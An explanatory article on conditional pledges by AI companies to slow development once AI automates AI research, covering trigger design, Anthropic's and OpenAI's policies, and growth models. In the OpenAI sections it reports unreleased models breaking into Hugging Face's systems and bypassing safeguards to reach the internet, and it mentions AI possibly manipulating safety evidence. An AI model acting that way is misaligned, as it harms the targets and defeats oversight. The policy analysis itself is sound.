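# Conditional pledges to slow frontier AI once AI research is automated

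## What a conditional slowdown pledge is

A conditional slowdown pledge is a promise to slow the development of artificial intelligence if a stated condition is met. The most important condition in the current debate is research automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems carry out themselves. A company might promise, for example, to stop training stronger models once its current models can run research projects without human direction. "If-then commitment" is an older name for this kind of pledge.

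In 2026, automated AI research stopped looking remote. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March and 26% in August (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies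 must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

Pledging a slowdown is different from calling for one or simply slowing down. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage. Six weeks is a substantial delay when, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had not published in advance a condition that would trigger this particular delay, as a conditional pledge is supposed to do, so an outsider could neither have predicted it nor say what would trigger another.

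### The parts of a pledge

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, say that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A full pledge needs somewhat more. It has six parts: whom it binds, the trigger, how someone measures the trigger, the slowdown obligation, the release condition, and enforcement. Here is an invented pledge, with invented numbers, that has all six:

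> Our company makes this pledge whatever our competitors do. If an outside evaluator finds in two consecutive quarterly reviews that AI systems complete more than half of our research projects without human direction, we will within two weeks stop training any model stronger than those we already have. We will resume when the same evaluator certifies that our monitoring caught at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that the evaluator planted in our systems. If we train in breach of this pledge, a trustee will pay a public fund for AI safety research $2 billion of our money, which is already in escrow.

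The pledge in this example binds one company. Its trigger is AI doing research projects undirected, and "more than half" is the threshold at which the trigger counts as met. The quarterly reviews are the measurement. The measurement needs to be specified separately because a company can name a clear trigger and still have no way of telling when it has been met. The outside evaluator decides unclear cases, such as whether a project counts as undirected if a researcher glanced at it twice.

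The slowdown obligation could take many other forms. The company might accept a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which it may not use a new model to improve future ones, or cap the computing power it uses for research. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and options for pausing particular research workloads in data centers. Some of these measures would hurt a company much more than others. A company probably wouldn't lose its place in the market by waiting two weeks, but it might if it stopped training altogether.

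A pledge needs a release condition, which sets when the slowdown ends, though drafters may be tempted to omit it because it applies only after an event that has not happened yet. Without one, either the company alone decides when it has slowed for long enough, or it faces an indefinite halt and has a strong incentive to deny that the trigger was ever met. Enforcement matters for a similar reason. If the only penalty for a breach is embarrassment, the pledge restrains the company only about as much as the company cares about its reputation at the time.

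### Three kinds of trigger

Most existing pledges take effect when a model can do some stated thing. OpenAI's milestones show what such a trigger might look like for research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028. A company could tie a slowdown to either milestone.

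A trigger can also be a measured rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried to measure this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. A pledge could set its threshold at, say, three times the earlier pace, regardless of what any single model can do.

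A trigger based on models' ability and one based on the rate of progress could take effect at different times. A model might pass every test of research skill while progress barely speeds up. Chan and colleagues list several possible reasons: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow steps such as training runs, which can take three months or more. The opposite can also happen. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, including people and computers, and places the dangerous transition at the point where the system's progress becomes self-amplifying. On that view, a company could reach this point before any of its models could work alone, and an ability trigger would miss it.

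The conduct of rivals can also trigger or cancel an obligation. Favaro and Clark's essay states that Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if there were systems for checking that developers worldwide had really slowed, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An "escape clause" lets a company drop its obligation if a rival that has made no such promise is about to overtake it.

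### Pledges that bind one party and pledges that bind several

A unilateral pledge, like the invented one above, binds its maker whatever rivals do, while a reciprocal pledge does so only if named rivals accept the same limit. Anthropic's statement of June 2026 is reciprocal in form, though loose, because it names no rivals and uses "expect" rather than the stronger "will".

Each type has a weakness. Favaro and Clark grant that one lab could pause immediately, but think this would achieve much less than a joint pause, since it would mainly change who is in front. A joint pause avoids this problem, but it may never begin if every lab waits for another to act. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement in July that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though no company felt able to slow down alone. By then, more than 1,200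 employees of AI companies had signed a letter urging Washington to back an international framework. A pledge with an escape clause is a compromise in which the maker slows first and is excused later if rivals press on.

Who makes the promise also affects how easily they can get out of it. A company can rewrite its own policy. A law applies to every company in a country, including those that would never have promised anything, and only the legislature can change it. A treaty binds states, each of which must then restrain its own developers. Amodei's plan of September 2026 covers all of these levels. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the last is for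 governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so even willing companies may need that support to make a reciprocal pledge. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also by Amodei, outlined legislation that would include speed limits.

### Degrees of research automation

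"Automated AI research" covers a wide range. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. AI can take over any of these in part or in whole. The technical report on an open Chinese model, *ZGCM-1* (2026), sets out five levels according to what people still do:

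| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic assistance | Helps with individual steps | Direct and carry out the work |
| 2. Partial automation | Executes procedures that people have written | Write the procedures and handle exceptions |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Manages routine work and adapts it | Approve the decisions that matter |
| 4. High autonomy | Plans, executes and repeats work by itself | Set the objectives and limits |
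| 5. Full autonomy | Also chooses research objectives and coordinates the stages | Give no routine direction |

At level 1, a programmer asks a chatbot for a few lines of code, while at level 5 a system decides what its successor should be, then designs and trains it. Level 5 differs from level 4 in that the system chooses the objectives, and models have been slow to catch up with people at this. Favaro and Clark report that Claude matched or beat skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment but still lagged well behind them in choosing goals.

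Anthropic uses a similar scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). None of the company's measured research work had reached AL5 in August 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). But a single grade for a whole company can mislead. In *ZGCM-1*, the levels ranged from 2 to 4 depending on the task, with more room for autonomy in operation than in design. A trigger such as "when our research reaches level 4" would therefore not specify which research must reach that level, or how much of it.

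The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is more confusing because it is used in two senses. In the broad sense, it means using AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it in roughly this way and allows for human involvement. Favaro and Clark use the phrase more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic's statement in June that "we are not there yet" therefore doesn't contradict its chief executive's statement in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen. *Full* recursive self-improvement is the clearer name for the version without humans. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which sorted 1,250 recent papers partly by how fully they closed the self-improvement loop, argues that the field's vocabulary hides large differences in ambition and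 risk. A pledge to slow down "at the onset of recursive self-improvement" would commit a company to very little unless it specified which kind.

A developer might want to slow down at this point because automation could speed up AI research and make it harder to oversee. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers at today's running costs. The better models they produced would join the work almost at once. People who no longer do the research would lose some of the expertise needed to spot faults in it, and they would have more of it to check. But automation could also improve oversight, since it frees people's time for checking and AI systems leave detailed logs of what they do.

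### Where the idea came from

In early 2023 METR, with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano, developed a question for AI companies about which abilities they would be unprepared to handle safely if their models showed them. The first companies published answers late that year, in documents now generally known as frontier safety policies. Under such a policy, a company lists dangerous abilities, tests for them, and matches each with safeguards, as METR's policy director explains in Painter (2025), *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. If the safeguards are not ready when the ability arrives, the company halts further work on capabilities until they are.

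Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk down. This is a strong obligation, but each company set its own threshold for when it applied, with advice from governments and others. In a separate and weaker promise, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government, but they did not yet set any.

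Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the early policies, stated the general form most plainly in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky's main example was a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting this advice and terrorists from stealing the model, and a developer who could do neither should not even store it. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous models soon could sign the same text as people who thought them decades away. The second group expected the pledge to require little of them beyond the tests.

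Under Karnofsky's formula, a developer has to slow down only if its safeguards are not ready on time. Many of the 2026 proposals instead require the slowdown itself, on the theory that safeguards need more time. Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary promises would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities forever, and he expected outside audits and then regulation to take over. In the primer, he suggested that early pledges could include an escape clause until then.

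Automated research was a late addition to these policies. Some early ones focused instead on "autonomous replication", in which a model spreads across the internet and funds itself through fraud. Painter came to think that automating AI research was the more important turning point, because it would then be hard to limit how fast progress might go. A company in that position could no longer say with confidence what its models were unable to do, so it could not rule out the weapons and hacking dangers that its other thresholds covered.

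## What AI companies have pledged about automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its frontier safety policy in October 2024, and OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category in its policy in April 2025. OpenAI now promises to halt development, but only once AI systems outdo human research scientists or speed up progress to about five times its 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold is much lower, a doubling of the pace, but passing it requires the company to tighten security and publish more, not to slow down.

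The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's framework has two levels for self-improvement, "High" and "Critical".

| | Threshold for AI research | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports with outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
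| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

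### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Replacing the whole research staff is the simpler of Anthropic's two tests. The other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It compares the pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest pace it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

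Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger step than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive might speed up progress by much less than double, since twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

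The company has had trouble defining this threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either faster progress overall or more productive researchers, and Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant faster progress overall. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because other causes of slowdown might continue to offset the help from AI.

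Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems made up the whole loss. Progress would look normal and Anthropic would not have met its threshold, even though half its progress came from AI. The threshold makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but less sense if the danger is that people lose their understanding of research they no longer do, since that would happen in this case too. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences.

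### What Anthropic must do once it meets the threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall pace and what it expected from future models, as reported by Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Under the policy, five things then follow:

- Anthropic funds and completes "moonshot" projects, which look for unconventional ways to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers in the world.
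- It keeps logs of all critical AI development work and has AI search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by employees or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude.
- It tests its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings.
- It gets better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders to whom it pays rewards for finding them.
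- It reports on all of this in public, with review by at least one outside expert.

These measures slow research only insofar as they take up staff and computing power. Anthropic had also begun or finished some of them before November. It had launched the moonshot projects by April, according to its record of policy changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the work on finding holes in safeguards as complete on October 6, after the company compared an automated system with its reward programs for biological weapons safeguards. Early preparation is good, and the original theory of if-then commitments called for it. But it means this threshold works mainly as a deadline for safeguards, and a company that meets the deadline can continue at full speed.

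Outside review is probably the most concrete of the new duties. Anthropic must send its risk report to at least one external reviewer if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must not have a financial stake in the company. They may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a model's training or release. The duty depends on a *model* crossing the threshold, so it is unclear how it applies when the company meets the threshold through its overall pace.

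Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that no user, thief or employee could use its models to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state or, for employees, the chief executive's level of access. The developer should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, and should treat its own evidence with suspicion, because AI systems may have produced much of it by then and could have manipulated it. A company that took this seriously might well have to pause, because nobody has yet shown how to make such an argument for a very capable model.

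But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. In the first version of its policy, it promised to pause if safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, but the company dropped that promise in its February 2026 rewrite. An obligation to delay now appears only in an appendix on competitors, where it depends on how far ahead Anthropic is or on how careful its rivals are. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in any other case and "would strongly consider" doing so. This gives some indication of the company's attitude, but it isn't much of a pledge, since any company is free to pause.

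Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what to develop next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review, and at least 200 employees see the complete report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it doesn't assess whether the company's decisions were good.

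### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI says it will "halt further development" at its Critical level, which is reached if either of two conditions is met. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI treats as a leading indicator because such a system could exist before progress speeds up. The second is a lagging indicator, a measured acceleration in progress. OpenAI's example is AI making an improvement like that from its model o1 to its successor o3 possible in about four weeks, with the company sustaining that speed for several months.

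Under the second test, a company could work at three or four times its 2024 pace indefinitely without having to halt. At five times its 2024 pace, it would make more than a year of progress at the earlier rate in the several months before the test was met. So if the promise restrains the company at all, it will mostly be through the first test, which depends on a judgment of what counts as "superhuman."

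The condition for resuming is even less clear. OpenAI will halt until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let the company resume once it had written the safeguards down. OpenAI probably does not intend that, because its framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while the company develops a Critical model. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the framework never defines those safeguards, and that OpenAI uses outside assessors for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

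OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

There is some evidence of what a halt might look like in practice, because the framework has the same rule for hacking ability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level there. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described its response:

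- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.
- It kept many jobs involving Astra paused until they could move to more secure systems, though others that already met the new standard went on.
- It required monitoring that used up computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models themselves used.

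OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* and set stronger safeguards for the model's release. These measures were burdensome, so OpenAI evidently took the threshold seriously. But they amounted to a partial and fairly short pause, which is less than the words "halt further development" might suggest on their own. It is also hard to know how much of the response was due to the promise, since a company whose model had just broken into another firm would have had good reason to stop and fix its security anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access.

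The promise may not last in its current form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. How it rewrites the rule on self-improvement matters because the rule comes very close to describing the automated researcher that OpenAI plans to build. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, pairs the goal of building that researcher with finding ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement loop. If the researcher were superhuman, OpenAI would meet its threshold for halting by achieving its goal.

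### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

Anthropic's policy may not require a slowdown at the research threshold, but the company announced one on November 30, 2026. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. The rule applies to capabilities research, so Anthropic can apparently use the new model for safety work during the wait. It can presumably also keep using older models for research of every kind.

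The waiting period is easier to apply than the research threshold because it begins when a training run ends, which has a clear date. Nobody has to work out whether progress has doubled and why. Someone does have to judge which models advance the frontier, but that is much easier. The waiting period also applies every time, regardless of how much of the research AI is doing.

Anthropic's wait is also short, and the company can change it. Amodei called it an experiment that might grow longer, and he recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times takes the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. This is plausible, though a company can consistently accept a short wait alone and a longer one if the law imposes it on everybody.

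Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, is a one-time measure. The company moved the start from November to January and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This is a sort of release condition, but Anthropic has not published a standard for "satisfied" and will judge its own work.

Amodei reported using the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These reassignments could matter as much as the delay, since a company that stops training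 for six weeks while its researchers prepare the next run may lose very little time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public but does not in itself slow research inside the company.

A more general policy may follow. In a roadmap of October 19, Anthropic set a goal of producing a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company reasoned that policies to stop the deployment of dangerous models may need a further element that addresses the pace of development. The framework could become the conditional pledge that the current policy lacks, but so far Anthropic has only set a goal of writing it. Under Anthropic's policy roadmap, goals are public targets against which the company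 grades itself, "not hard commitments". The deadline also falls in the month when the next training run may begin, so the framework might come too late to govern that run.

### Commitments across the industry

Firm promises to halt were already rare before these changes. A study published in December 2025 scored the frontier safety policies of twelve AI companies, including their commitment to halting development. The highest score for that commitment was 50%, and eight companies scored 25% or less. Those scores are now partly out of date. Anthropic has since completely rewritten its policy and amended it four more times, and its score is unlikely to have risen because the policy no longer includes the promise to pause. OpenAI's rewrite could raise or lower its score.

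Leaders of AI companies have recently proposed more than their companies have pledged. According to Lotz, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on the day of Anthropic's announcement that suggested shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. An essay like this does not commit OpenAI to stop at any particular point.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, seems to do more to support outside scrutiny than to control the pace of development. Anthropic decided to accept embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry," which is weaker than requiring them. He connects the accord only with the evaluator part of the September plan, not with the part in which governments and companies would jointly govern the speed of development. Evaluators with good access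 could find out whether a company had met a research threshold or broken a waiting period, but they would need a pledge to check its conduct against.

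## The case for fixing the trigger in advance

Experts disagree widely about whether AI will soon transform AI research. Supporters of conditional pledges think companies and governments can still agree on a plan, provided they do so before it happens.

Suppose one official thinks it 70% likely that AI will triple the pace of AI progress by 2028, and another thinks it 2% likely. They won't agree to halt development today, but both might accept that labs should halt if the pace does triple while their security is still weak. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes this argument for frontier safety policies in general, provided tests are accurate enough to show whether the condition for halting has been met. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, applied the argument to research automation in 2026, reasoning that some disputes about slowing down are really about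 how much speed-up is possible, so concrete thresholds might let the two camps compromise.

Another advantage of the pledge is that it requires only tests and preparation until the trigger is met. A halt today would delay new medicines and other benefits even if the feared acceleration never came. If a halt comes later, safety researchers will have stronger models to study during it.

Naming the trigger early also helps a company prepare. A company that has said which ability it isn't ready for can estimate when that ability will arrive and staff its safety work accordingly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) offers some evidence that this works. In it, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, says he believes the company's scaling policy made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed many departments with other priorities,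 and a public target backed by the leadership got them to cooperate.

But the deadline worked much less well for the company's stricter thresholds, including the one for AI research. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by the deadline. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this within about two years without drastically slowing AI development, and the urgency disappeared. He concluded that a target should be ambitious but achievable. This is a problem for a research trigger, because the safeguards it calls for are among the hardest to achieve. METR thought in 2023 that these safeguards might require major scientific advances, and that a company might have to commit to pausing indefinitely until it had them.

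The last argument for fixing the trigger in advance is that it reduces the influence of self-interest. A company with a model that would put it ahead of its rivals has a strong reason to find the risks acceptable. Someone who drafts the rule years earlier doesn't know which company will be ahead or which model that company will have to shelve. Governments also have interests, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favors. The Institute for Progress adds that politicians without a plan might respond to a frightening event with a crude measure such as a ban on data centers.

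Karnofsky's experience suggests that setting a rule early shifts the pressure to the decision about whether a model meets the threshold. If Anthropic had declared that a model met the old research threshold, its policy would have required the company to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models fell short, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. The company could have avoided the requirement without rewriting the rule, by interpreting the tests generously.

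### Why research automation is the trigger

A dangerous AI ability usually threatens one particular kind of harm. Automated AI research could bring forward all such abilities at once, faster than society can prepare for them. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one.

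The feared mechanism is recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues focus on software (algorithms, data, code and training methods) because new chips take years to make. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second, they estimate that automation could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models cost no more to run than today's.

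A huge workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The paper calls the returns to research effort *r*. If *r* is above 1, growth in the workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the pace is steady, and below 1 progress slows. Estimates from historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI.

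To turn this into a speed, Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research and that the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality, *A*. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much progress extra research labor yields, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. The average estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

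These figures are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. The 90% ranges for *r* in the three subfields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third rules out fading progress. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so *r* could be higher.

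A shortage of computing power might stop the loop. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They also extrapolate from recent trends that, by mid-2028, AI will be able to complete research projects lasting months. The Institute for Progress found mixed signs of acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarking showed a faster trend with its Mythos models, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

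This is weak evidence for stopping today but fairly good evidence for having a plan, especially because Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to move faster than normal policymaking. A trigger based on the rate of progress also makes it less important to settle the value of *r* beforehand, because if diminishing returns dominate, the pace never triples and nobody has to stop.

### A threefold speed-up

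The research group Forethought proposed such a trigger in a rough research note, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). Its danger threshold is AI that could make a lab's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. One measure of software progress is how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. In Forethought's example it halves every year at the old pace, so the gain over a period is 2 raised to the number of halvings:

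| Pace of software progress | Training needs halve every | Gain in one year | Time to an eightfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020–23 | 12 months | 2-fold | 36 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 4-fold | 18 months |
| Three times as fast | 4 months | 8-fold | 12 months |

Forethought compares an eightfold gain to making the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without more training compute. It considers this more alarming than the original step because it would start from a far more capable system. It also thinks AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks to produce such a speed-up, and that progress might accelerate further soon afterwards.

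A lab that waited for the threefold speed-up would be acting late, so Forethought wants it to pause at either of two warning signs unless it already has strong protections:

- The lab makes three years of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the example, this means an eightfold fall in training needs. Labs would check every two months. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough.
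- AI can do many research tasks by itself. A lab might set ten tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them could not speed up progress much. This guards against a sudden jump from little acceleration to a great deal.

The most important protections are security against hostile states and the lab's own AI, controls that stop AI from corrupting the development of its successors, and a responsible outside organization that must approve high-stakes decisions. Forethought also suggests a speed limit and, more tentatively, that labs devote at least twice as much computing power to alignment as to capabilities when running models internally. A lab could drop either one if keeping it would put the lab behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

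Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of progress in overall capabilities, resembles the earlier of these warning signs, although it counts gains from computing power as well as software. The main difference is that Forethought would have the lab pause at that point if its protections weren't ready.

The size of the speed-up depends on the baseline. Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If training needs halved only once a year in 2020–23, that would be 2.7 times the old pace, well past the warning sign. But the annual halving was only an illustration, and a faster baseline would give a smaller speed-up. A lab would have to publish its own figure for 2020–23 when it made this pledge, or it could dispute the figure later. If the pace doubled and nobody knew why, Forethought would have the lab pause, at least temporarily,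 while it found out.

### Two thresholds that serve as deadlines

Some thresholds mark when a developer should be ready rather than when it should stop. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two of these, following a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its contributors work at Chinese universities and laboratories as well as Western safety organizations, an unusual mix that makes their agreement more interesting.

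They define Threshold One, at which AI agents automate most internal research and engineering, by comparing two losses. A lab has reached it if giving up AI agents in its software research would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should do two things:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even as AI takes over this work;
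- have robust tools for detecting internal AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

Threshold Two concerns the speed of dangerous improvement. AI agents reach it if they can improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level quickly, for example within a year. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must also be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, developers should:

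- rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that appears or grows because of AI-accelerated research;
- have security that prevents outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing their critical software.

The thresholds are separate because a lab could automate most of its work without getting rapid improvement from it, and so might never reach Threshold Two. Most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to start immediately. But they call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they propose no specific metric for Threshold Two. A developer that reached a threshold unprepared would have missed a goal without breaking a promise, and none of the four recommendations would require it to slow down.

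### Moving resources instead of stopping

The Institute for Progress wants companies to change what they work on once they pass a threshold. Government and industry would first specify which automated research activities carry severe risks, and at what level. A company that passed that level would have an incentive to move computing power and staff toward either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Spreading AI would mean running models for customers and building new applications. Safety work would include making models better behaved and making society more resilient, with stronger cyber defenses and faster detection of new diseases.

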